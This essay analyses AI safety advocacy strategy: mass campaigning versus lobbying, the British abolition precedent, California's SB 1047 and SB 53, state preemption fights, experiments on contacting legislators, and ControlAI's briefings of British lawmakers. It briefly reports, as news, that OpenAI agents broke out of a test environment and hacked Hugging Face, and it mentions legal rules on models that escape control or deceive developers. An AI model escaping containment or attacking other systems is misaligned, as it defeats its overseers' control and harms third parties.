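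A third reader gave an example from a US Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman of his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but then raised the subject of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. Only after Gary Marcus, another witness, told the senators that Altman had not stated his worst fear did Altman say that the industry might cause significant harm to the world.

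The argument for candour is about what to say, so campaigners can also follow it in private meetings, as ControlAI does. It favours public campaigning mainly because people who depend on access to companies or officials have a reason to hedge, while protesters have little access to lose.

### Starting with the concerns people already have

Soares wants campaigners to lead with extinction, but other advocates of public campaigning think this keeps the movement small. A "Stop the AI Race" protest against superintelligence in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men. Transformer contrasts this turnout with wider public discontent about AI, citing an NBC News poll in which voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

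The proposed remedy is to begin with jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. Alex McCoy, who led the left wing of Humans First before the group became purely conservative, calls these symptoms of a deeper problem: a few billionaires are gaining enormous, unchecked power. He thinks people who worry about the symptoms can also accept the more distant danger. "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," he said, referring to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, is mainly concerned about extinction but would take "side roads" to the subject. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* likewise asks whether emphasizing catastrophe helps explain why public concern has produced so few laws.

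Poll results give this argument some support. In a 2025 survey by the research group Seismic, extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. This is compatible with YouGov's finding that 76% worried about extinction, since people can agree that a danger is real and still care more about others. Women in the Seismic survey were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in AI safety, so the field may be missing many of its most likely supporters.

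One campaigner's experience has been less encouraging. The campaigner, who spent about a year at PauseAI's global organisation, began with the same plan, expecting that people who joined over copyright or jobs would later come to care about extinction risk. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The campaigner now thinks that every protest should lead with extinction, even those about smaller matters such as a company's broken promise. This is one person's account of a small organisation, and a group with more money or better contacts among artists might have done better. But Transformer acknowledges that there is no hard numerical evidence that a broader movement would make regulation easier.

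A broad coalition can also drop the demand that its safety campaigners joined to make. In September 2026 Michaël Trazzi, an organiser with Stop The AI Race, took part in a radio discussion about a rally at OpenAI's developer conference, with organisers from labour, housing, Arab community and climate groups. According to KALW's *'CloseAI* (2026), the activists wanted OpenAI to end its contracts with the military and ICE and to sign a pledge to protect the midterm elections. A company could do all of this and still train its next model on schedule. The rally's slogan, "No killer robots for ICE, war and fascism", would also put off most of the conservatives other campaigners are trying to recruit.

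### British abolition as a precedent

Campaigners often justify public pressure by citing movements that won. Elmore's examples are the end of American slavery, votes for women, Prohibition, the stigma against drunk driving and the American drinking age of 21. The British campaign against slavery is a useful test case because its dates show what happened when public pressure peaked.

Quakers initiated the organised campaign against the British slave trade in 1787. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces its timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath. The campaigners held speaking tours, set up local branches and organised boycotts, and by April 1792 about 390,000 people had signed their petitions. According to Truthout's *What the Abolition of the British Slave Trade Can Teach Us*, the trade's defenders spent the equivalent of millions of dollars on advertising, lobbyists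 and essayists. The trade continued for 15 years after the 1792 petitions.

William Wilberforce took the demand for abolition into Parliament in the 1780s and kept it alive through the 1790s, when war had made politicians hostile to reform and Parliament put off a decision by asking for further study. Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters* credits him with recognising in 1807 that the British establishment was at last open to persuasion. Parliament voted that year to abolish the slave trade, but people already enslaved in the empire did not gain their freedom until the 1830s. Petitioning had resumed by then, and by one estimate a fifth of British men over 15 signed anti-slavery petitions in 1833.

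The petitions of 1792 were unprecedented in size but did not end the slave trade, so mass support was not enough by itself. It may still have been necessary, because Wilberforce was asking Parliament to give up a profitable business and needed evidence that the country wanted it to. The boycott of slave-grown sugar seems to have mattered less. Faunalytics' *What Can British Anti-Slavery Teach Us About Animal Advocacy?* summarises a Sentience Institute study, which concluded that advocates should prioritise political and institutional change over consumers' choices. For an AI campaign, this suggests asking supporters to write to their legislators before asking them to give up chatbots.

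The slow pace of abolition is a serious problem for the analogy. Abolitionists needed 20 years to end the slave trade and about 50 to free the people already enslaved. At that speed, a campaign that began with PauseAI's founding in 2023 would win its first major law in 2043. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of this decade. If he is even roughly right, a campaign that slow would succeed too late.

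Modern movements can grow faster. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, by a writer at Social Change Lab, cites Greta Thunberg, who began protesting alone outside the Swedish parliament in 2018 and soon had millions of students striking around the world. In 2019, after Extinction Rebellion's protests in London, the British Parliament adopted the language of a "climate emergency". But the article says that both followed decades of activism and scientific warnings, a foundation the AI safety movement lacks.

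All these precedents also have a selection problem, because people remember the movements that won. Social Change Lab names five ingredients that it believes consistently determine whether a movement takes off: grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunity. Its examples include the civil rights movement and the protests after the Chernobyl disaster. Testing the list would also require looking for movements that had all five and failed. The successes are also less reassuring than they look. Prohibition lasted only from 1920 to 1933, and Brown argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that British abolition was not inevitable. If abolition depended on the circumstances of one war, equally capable campaigners in other circumstances may have lost and been forgotten.

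### What the newest groups propose

Events in 2026 have come close to providing the trigger that Social Change Lab thought was missing. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups then doubled to about 100 a week, and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to a Guardian report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. Although these are large increases for PauseAI, the numbers are still tiny for a mass movement. Pull The Plug, which says it has an anonymous funder in the AI industry, had only about 300 members. Its *Let People Control AI* advertises a national march in London on December 5, 2026, with an agenda that includes misinformation, copyright, data centres and public services.

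Other groups are organising more slowly and locally. A coalition in Pittsburgh, made up of a university effective altruism chapter, a student Democratic group and two unions of about 1,000 members each, aims for a treaty between the United States and China. Humans in Control has the most detailed plan. It uses a "snowflake" model, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead their own teams. Vael Gates founded the group in January 2026 and in August handed its leadership to Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org.

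The group's three principles are that AI should help people and not replace them, that companies and governments should be responsible for harm, and that nobody should build AI that humans cannot control. Together they combine the argument from breadth with the older concern about control. The group's public events begin with the more familiar worries. It scheduled free presentations around the country for November 14, 2026, including one at the public library in Issaquah, Washington. KNKX's listing, *AI Reality Check*, describes a plain-language presentation about "our jobs, our kids, and our future".

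Humans in Control focuses on states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, where candidates still forming their views meet voters in person and a few volunteers can get their attention. The group hopes that the winner will take executive action on AI early in 2029. In the longer term, it wants an international agreement to ban developing superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that humans can control it. An executive order would be as easy to revoke as Biden's was, but the president also directs negotiations with other governments, so the office is a reasonable target for a group that wants a treaty. The schedule is harder to defend to anyone who shares Coxon's fears, because it leaves only about a year before the end of the decade.

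In *Announcing Humans in Control*, Gates and Warnow list several ways the plan could fail. Organising in person may be too slow for 2028, and people who care about present harms may not want to campaign about loss of control. Volunteers may also end up promoting policies that do nothing about the largest risks. The group hopes training will prevent this, and it refuses donations from founders and senior executives of frontier AI companies but accepts them from other employees. Gates and Warnow think it is too early to know whether volunteers will stay and build teams that can run without staff. Even if that happens, they expect a treaty to need diplomats, policy specialists and technical work on verification as well as public pressure.

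## The case for using both, and the laws won and lost that way

Encode, the youth-led group that helped pass California's SB 53, has tried both strategies. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, at age 15, as a grassroots network of students, and it has since become a professional organisation that negotiates bills with legislators. In an interview recorded in May 2026, Revanur told 80,000 Hours that her philosophy for very uncertain situations is "if you do everything, you will win".

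People who hold this third position think public campaigns and institutional lobbying each supply something the other lacks, though they don't necessarily think one organisation should do both. 80,000 Hours notes that advocacy groups tend to specialise in meeting decision-makers, building coalitions, organising calls and protests, or shaping public opinion. A movement can use both strategies even if most of its groups use only one.

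### How each strategy could help the other

Public concern can help legislators stand up to industry, as Elmore argued. Revanur adds that money buys the most influence when voters aren't paying attention. Her example is Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. By her estimate, the candidates it backed won about 90% of their races in 2024. Few people choose a candidate over cryptocurrency, so candidates could give the industry what it wanted without losing many votes. If voters come to care much more about AI, the same spending should buy less influence.

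Specialists turn public feeling into legal text. California lets outside organisations cosponsor bills, which let Encode join many of the negotiations over SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047. According to Revanur, industry lobbyists wanted to remove SB 53's coverage of AI models that companies use only internally. Few protesters would have noticed that change, but Revanur says Encode helped prevent it.

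Ambitious demands might also make modest ones easier to accept, as Elmore predicted the demand for a pause would. Revanur is less sure. She thinks asking for too much too early can make matters worse, and that SB 1047 may have done so to some extent. The word "liability" alone provoked opposition, although she says the bill did not propose strict liability, which would make a company responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. She prefers to require the whole industry to take precautions that a few companies already take voluntarily.

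Even a defeated bill can leave behind allies who have worked together and legislators who understand the subject. Campaigners also learn from it what a governor will refuse to sign.

### Why Encode moved from volunteers to coalitions

Encode's student volunteers could produce a lot of activity, such as getting many people in one state to phone their member of Congress. But organising unpaid high school and college students was hard work, and Revanur concluded that it seldom led to the political outcomes Encode wanted. She also doubted that she could honestly speak for the public, since people's opinions on AI vary widely and are often half formed.

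Encode now brings together groups that already have a stake in some part of AI policy, including mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths, musicians and actors who fear voice cloning, and family-first conservatives. Each group speaks for itself. This is close to the model of narrow constituencies that Leicht recommends, and it makes accusations of astroturfing less credible, because a bereaved mother has her own reasons to testify, whoever invited her. But campaigners still choose whom to invite, so legislators may hear a selective version of public opinion.

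A coalition this varied may agree on very little. Revanur admits that it is much easier to unite people against a common enemy than behind a common proposal. Encode therefore keeps internal rules about what it will support. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, checks partners' child safety bills for effects on free speech. If Revanur is right, coalitions like hers should be better at stopping bad laws than at passing strong ones.

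Working in public and in private at the same time also creates problems within a single organisation. During the final negotiations over SB 53 in 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home during dinner to serve a subpoena from OpenAI. The company called this routine litigation. Encode had earlier filed a court brief criticising OpenAI's restructuring. Calvin's account drew 6 million views on Twitter, but Revanur's statement was conciliatory enough that her interviewer asked whether OpenAI had intimidated her. She replied that Encode would face OpenAI's lobbyists over every state bill and needed to be able to work with them.

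### California's two attempts

In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to The Hill, it would have required safety testing before release and held developers liable for severe harm. Encode recruited labour unions and Hollywood actors to support the bill, and Elon Musk endorsed it. The tech industry lobbied intensely to defeat it (Brice, 2024, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). OpenAI opposed it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), and Congresswoman Nancy Pelosi criticised it (JURIST, 2024, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*). The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

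In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and said a California-only law might be justified if Congress did not act. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that on the same day he recruited leading experts to advise the state.

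Wiener introduced a placeholder bill, SB 53, in January 2025. An early version passed the Senate 37–0 on May 28, according to the California Legislature (2025). That vote came before the governor's experts published their final report in June, so it is weak evidence of support for the eventual law. The experts recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener based the final bill on these ideas. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records votes of 59–7 in the Assembly on September 12 and 29–8 in the Senate the next day. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, a year after his veto.

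| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models cost more than $100 million to train | Those using more than 10²⁶ training operations, with the main duties for companies earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety testing | Required before release | Companies publish how they assess and reduce risks, with no set standard |
| Responsibility for harm | Liability for severe harm | No new liability for harm, but penalties of up to $1 million for breaking the law's rules |
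| Shutdown | Developers must be able to turn off models they control | No such requirement |
| Oversight | A new state board | Existing state offices |
| Outside audits | Required | Dropped during negotiations |

SB 53 also became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents. They removed audits that would have begun in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They also barred California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models. The bill's sponsors accepted this preemption of local laws even though they have opposed federal preemption of state laws.

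Encode's clause on internal models survived in a reduced form. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, but the summaries are confidential, so officials will learn about dangers that the public can't campaign on. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. A model that escapes its developer's control counts as a loss of control only if somebody is killed or injured. Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so a similar escape might be reportable only under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers.

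Newsom's preferences explain much of the change from veto to signature. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presents the law as a response to his experts' report and to the federal government's failure to act. His change of mind is better explained by the new bill's lighter duties and its origin in a process he had started than by his earlier complaint about covering only the largest models, since SB 53 also covers only those. According to 80,000 Hours, his office largely stayed out of the negotiations until August and then brokered the final terms.

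The industry was less united by then. Anthropic supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, but three other business groups offered to drop their opposition if legislators amended it. OpenAI had ended its formal opposition, though Revanur says it kept lobbying against the bill. The division over SB 1047 had been smaller. One company told Newsom that the bill's benefits would probably outweigh its costs. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) quotes the same company as finding parts of the bill "concerning or ambiguous".

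The contribution of public pressure is harder to see. 80,000 Hours' account of SB 53 centers on Wiener, the cosponsors, the companies and the governor's office, and hardly mentions protesters. Unions and civil society groups supported the bill, which may have reassured legislators that it had a constituency. Revanur also concedes that legislators became more anxious about AI after companies released reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

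Qureshi, who interviewed Revanur, summarises her view as "SB-1047 had to fail so SB-53 could succeed". The best evidence for this is the expert panel Newsom created when he vetoed the first bill. The panel gave Wiener a template and political credibility for the second. Encode had also built a relationship with Wiener's office and a list of allies. But Newsom might have signed a modest bill in 2024 if Wiener had sent him one, in which case the ambitious version delayed California's law by a year. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel", so the delay did not produce a stronger law either.

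### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, has much the same requirements as SB 53. The advocacy group Secure AI Project helped lead the campaign for it. Revanur thinks California's example made Encode's work in New York easier. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

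The industry's strongest response was electoral. In November 2025 the super PAC Leading the Future chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) thought the attack had helped an obscure candidate by making him the industry's first enemy. Bores lost, but New York kept the law. His defeat might still make other legislators less willing to sponsor similar bills, and counting the laws passed would not show that effect.

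Illinois went further than California or New York. In late May 2026 its legislature passed SB 315, which included the outside audits that California had dropped, and the bill became law in July. OpenAI, which had opposed audits during the negotiations over SB 53, supported the Illinois bill. According to Revanur, the company changed its position partly because employees had started to notice its political activities and complain about them, and partly because outside groups had kept up the pressure while remaining willing to talk. She also suspects that some people at OpenAI had realised that attacking moderate legislators might lead angry voters to elect much harsher ones.

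These explanations combine inside and outside pressure, but Revanur warns against giving Encode's relationship with OpenAI all the credit. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons. A company that expects audits to become law has an interest in helping to write the rules, and a large developer can afford an auditor more easily than a small rival.

Illinois's audit requirement shows that a weak law in one state does not always prevent a stronger one in another. When her interviewer suggested that California's SB 53 might set a low standard for other states to copy, Revanur replied that governors and legislators feel safer once another state has faced the lobbying and received public credit, which allows the next state to ask for more. Illinois fits her account, though it might have required audits without California's example.

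### The vote against a federal moratorium

While California was working on SB 53, Congress was considering a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium on July 1, 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This is the most lopsided victory in any of these campaigns, and several groups have claimed part of the credit.

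Leicht gives populist conservatives most of the credit for defeating the moratorium. In his account, public opposition reached the Senate through Steve Bannon, a broadcaster and former adviser to Trump, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Senators believed this opposition was genuine, and the moratorium's supporters had no good answer to it. He thinks PauseAI contributed very little by comparison, and that this was fortunate. If safety groups had spent the previous months organising on the populist right, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the phone calls as the work of paid campaigners.

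Revanur gives more weight to coordination. Conservatives, musicians, bereaved parents and safety researchers do not usually work together, and she doubts that all of them would have found one another without help. Encode worked on bringing them together with Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington. One of Revanur's colleagues runs monthly calls for hundreds of allies. Revanur was describing the whole series of preemption fights up to May 2026, so her claims are less specific than Leicht's about the Senate vote.

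Both accounts may be partly right, but Leicht's fits the vote better. Every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, so the surprising votes came from Republicans, whom Bannon and Blackburn were well placed to influence. Encode's coalition also included conservatives, and its organising may have given them better arguments and more allies. Blackburn also had a local reason to care, because Tennessee's music industry has a lot to lose from voice cloning.

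State governments also had their own interest in joining the campaign against the moratorium, which would have taken away some of their powers. Senators could oppose it on grounds of states' rights without having a view on dangerous AI, so the coalition's success does not show that 99 senators would support a safety law. Opponents only had to agree that states should be free to act, even if they disagreed about what states should do, which fits Revanur's point about common enemies.

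### Later attempts at preemption

The moratorium's supporters tried again within months. In November 2025 Trump was pressing to stop states from regulating AI, and Republicans were openly divided. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene argued that states must keep the right to make their own laws. On December 11 Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to cancel state laws.

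The administration also pressured individual states. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a law on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers. The bill passed a House committee without dissent, but on February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader calling it "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then won a Senate seat by beating a sitting Republican in the June primary, with 69.5% of the vote. His win suggests that defying the White House did him little harm with Republican voters.

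The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement before any court had ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. Connecticut, by contrast, passed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, asked the governor to veto it. Campaigners had kept preemption out of federal law, but that did not protect every state bill from federal pressure.

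The argument for one national rulebook is serious. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, says conflicting definitions and duties fall hardest on small companies. The group also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though most of this is tax revenue it expects if companies adopt AI faster. Many safety campaigners would also welcome a strong federal law. Revanur wants one that improves on the state laws, and objects to preemption that replaces them with something weaker.

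Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to offer both sides something in a draft bill they released on June 4. The draft would have frozen some state AI laws for three years in return for federal rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The rules included audits of the leading AI companies twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group said it did too little about advanced AI. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

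Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Trahan published an outline that changed this to "floor preemption", which lets states keep any law stricter than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

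In less than 18 months, Congress had gone from considering a ten-year moratorium to considering a federal minimum. Revanur had argued in May that state laws gave her side leverage, because opponents of preemption would not negotiate unless Congress offered something stronger than the states already had. She also thought the other side had weakened itself, because the White House, companies and trade groups could not agree on what to offer. Trahan's revision fits this account, but the election is a simpler explanation for its timing, because a Democratic House majority made Obernolte's support less important.

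Trahan's version would still need the signature of a president who wants light regulation, or enough votes to override his veto. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that neither Fiefia nor Butler, speaking in Washington on December 1, expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Schruers expected some progress but doubted that it would be comprehensive. The Cato Institute, which favours lighter regulation, predicts that a stalled Congress could lead to more state legislation. The states would then remain the main place for campaigners to try combining the two strategies.

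### Who deserves the credit

Most of the detailed accounts of these campaigns come from people and organisations with a stake in which approach works. Revanur leads one of the organisations whose influence she describes, 80,000 Hours encourages its readers to take up advocacy as a career, and Leicht used the moratorium vote to argue against building a popular movement. They may still be right, but all three have reasons to notice some causes more than others.

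Several possible causes also changed at the same time. Between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53, AI models became more capable, Wiener asked for less, the governor's experts published their report, and campaigners gained a year's experience. Any of these could have been decisive, and nobody can test whether Newsom would still have signed if one had been missing.

Comparing states helps only a little. Illinois passed a stronger law than California, while Utah failed to pass a similar one, but Illinois and Utah differ in which party governs them and in how much their legislators care about the opinion of a Republican White House. The comparison also has the same selection problem as the historical precedents, since campaigners seldom publish the history of a bill that never reached a committee.

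The claim that campaigners change what legislators do is the easiest to test directly. A researcher could compare legislators whom campaigners contacted with similar ones they did not, ideally after choosing the two groups at random, but none of these campaigns was set up that way.

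## Whether contact changes what lawmakers do

Political scientists have run randomised experiments in American legislatures to test whether contact changes what lawmakers do. Some tested information from experts and lobbyists, and others tested messages from voters. Voters' messages have the better record so far, but there are few experiments and most are not about AI.

### Information from experts and lobbyists

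In an experiment that did concern AI, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislators. Some received a story, some received expert information, and a comparison group received a more general message. The story and the expert information each raised engagement, such as clicking on a link, by roughly 30% over the general message.

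Stories therefore attracted about as much interest as expertise did, even on a technical subject. The 30% increase is relative, so if 10 in 100 legislators clicked on a link in the general message, about 13 in 100 would click on one in the others. The person clicking might also be an aide, and clicking did not commit anyone to support anything.

*The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, looked for effects closer to legislation through four field experiments in two state legislatures. Lobbying aimed at randomly chosen legislators had no detectable effect on what they did. This is the most direct test of the top-down strategy, and its result is discouraging.

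Legislatures are too small for an experiment to reliably detect modest effects, so finding no effect does not prove that lobbying is useless. Suppose 100 legislators divide evenly on a bill and lobbyists approach 50 of them. Even if the lobbying does nothing, the share voting yes will differ between the two groups by 10 points or more about a third of the time. Researchers can reduce this noise by accounting for party and repeating the experiment, but they could still miss an effect of a few points, which is large enough to decide a close vote.

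Lobbyists also have to get meetings. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All the members were campaign donors, but the organisation described them to some offices only as local constituents. Offices told they were donors made senior policymakers available three to four times as often. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed votes, but it suggests that safety groups without wealthy supporters will find it harder to reach senior people in Washington than the industry will.

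### Messages from voters

*Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (Bergan, 2009) studied an email campaign for a smoke-free workplace law in New Hampshire. Supporters emailed randomly chosen state legislators, and Bergan compared those legislators' votes with the votes of members the campaign did not contact. He found that the emails had a substantial effect.

In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) describe a similar test in Michigan, in which constituents phoned randomly chosen legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the probability that a legislator would support the bill by about 12 percentage points. The same effect across Michigan's entire 110-member House would add about 13 votes.

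Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested the effect of sending legislators polling results rather than appeals from voters. They polled people in New Mexico about a state spending proposal and sent randomly chosen legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than their colleagues to vote as their constituents wanted. The results could push a vote in either direction, so a campaign using this method needs to know that local opinion is on its side.

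| Experiment | Contact tested | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | Emails with stories or expert information on AI | Engagement, such as clicks | Roughly 30% higher than for a general message |
| Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer | Lobbying in two state legislatures | Legislators' behaviour | No detectable effect |
| Kalla and Broockman | Meeting requests from donors or "constituents" | Access to senior policymakers | Three to four times more often for donors |
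| Bergan | Emails from a bill's supporters | Votes | Substantial effect |
| Bergan and Cole | Telephone calls from constituents | Support for a bill | About 12 percentage points higher |
| Butler and Nickerson | Poll results for the legislator's district | Votes | Much closer to local opinion |

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Opening a link takes a legislator almost no effort and a meeting takes some time, but a vote can lose a legislator allies or an election. Schiff and Schiff's positive result and the null result in *The Limits of Lobbying* are compatible, because expert information may get legislators' attention without changing their decisions.

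Who contacts the legislator probably matters as well. A voter's call is evidence about the next election, whereas a lobbyist mostly tells a legislator what an interest group wants, which the legislator could often guess. Butler and Nickerson's result suggests that legislators do not know their districts' opinions very well and will use better information when they get it.

The successful voter campaigns also had favourable conditions. New Hampshire's House has 400 members, each paid $100 a year and representing about 3,500 people, so a few emails may stand out. A British MP represents about 100,000 people and a member of the US House more than 700,000. Bullying is easy to understand, and few organisations lobby against measures to stop it. A bill on frontier AI is harder to explain and has wealthy opponents.

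The experiments that found an effect may also have overestimated it because their samples were small. In a small experiment, a result is usually statistically significant only if the measured effect is large, and journals have tended to prefer positive findings. The true effect of constituents' calls could be well below 12 points and still be useful. None of the six experiments compared a briefing with voters' messages on the same bill, so they don't show which is better for AI safety.

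### How ControlAI works in Britain

ControlAI's British campaign is the largest practical trial of briefing lawmakers about extinction risk. Its sequence runs:

*cold approach → briefing → signature → public statement → parliamentary action*

The group began without contacts in Parliament. García Martínez (2025), one of its policy advisors, describes the early work in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to others and following up repeatedly. Those who agreed to meet received a 45-minute briefing, usually from two staff members. She estimates that 80% to 85% of those briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes.

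García Martínez opens the briefing with the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company leaders called reducing extinction risk from AI a global priority, rather than with her own prediction, and lets the lawmaker read the signatories' names. She then explains that developers train AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so even experts are unsure how the systems work. She brings press articles and a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Her briefings therefore include some of the information about public opinion that Butler and Nickerson tested, although an MP learns less from a national poll than from a local one.

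At the end she asks for a signature on a statement. Signatories repeat the experts' warning, say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask Britain to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation" on the most powerful AI. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, which is useful evidence for the candour that Soares recommends. But the statement does not call for a ban, and Labour MPs who sign it are only asking their own government to keep its promise.

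García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the campaign's first ten or so supporters were the hardest to recruit, because nobody wanted to go first. Numbers then rose steadily with each round of briefings. After 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. She adds that by then more constituents were writing to their MPs, and that sexualised deepfakes and faster AI progress had made the subject harder to ignore. Any of these changes could have sped up recruitment.

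Most of the figures come from ControlAI or from people close to it. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which lgonza co-wrote, is the most detailed assessment. Its writers disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and that they let ControlAI comment on a draft. A shorter account by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), covers the group's work in several countries.

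| Measure | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentarians briefed by mid-May 2025 | Over 70 | García Martínez, ControlAI |
| Share of them who gave support | About 1 in 3 | García Martínez, ControlAI |
| Introductory briefings by February 2026 | 140, of which 14 were with staff only | García Martínez, ControlAI |
| Meetings by May 2026 | More than 160 | lgonza and co-author, partly from ControlAI's data |
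| Share who signed after a meeting, by May 2026 | 48.5% | lgonza and co-author, partly from ControlAI's data |
| Signatories by 5 May 2026 | 125: 93 at Westminster and 32 in devolved legislatures | lgonza and co-author, partly from ControlAI's data |
| Emails from British subscribers | Over 10,000, credited with 5 to 10 signatories | lgonza and co-author, as an estimate |
| Messages to British and American lawmakers | Over 160,000, from over 30,000 people | Andrea Miotti, ControlAI |

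The assessment ranks ControlAI at or near the top of nine British campaigns for speed of recruitment, given its small staff. The ranking depends on the start date and on whether one counts only MPs. The assessment counts 125 signatures in the 16 months from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, and only about half of the 93 Westminster signatories were MPs. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 MPs in about 12 months in 2011, but it had a familiar issue and well-connected leaders. ControlAI had about three people briefing British politicians on a subject that few of them knew.

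### Comparing briefings with emails

In the early figures, one briefing in three produced a supporter, and the later rate was almost one in two. If 10,000 emails produced 5 to 10 signatories, each signatory took 1,000 to 2,000 emails. That would make a briefing appear hundreds of times as effective as an email.

The rates measure different things. The 48.5% covers only lawmakers who accepted a meeting, and they may already have been sympathetic. ControlAI says it approached all British lawmakers. The 125 signatories, some of whom signed without a briefing, were about 8.9% of that total by the assessment's count. The 8.9% is a better guide to what a campaign can expect from a whole legislature.

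Some of the supporters ControlAI lists, such as Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, were interested in AI before ControlAI began. A briefing may have given them something to sign without changing their views.

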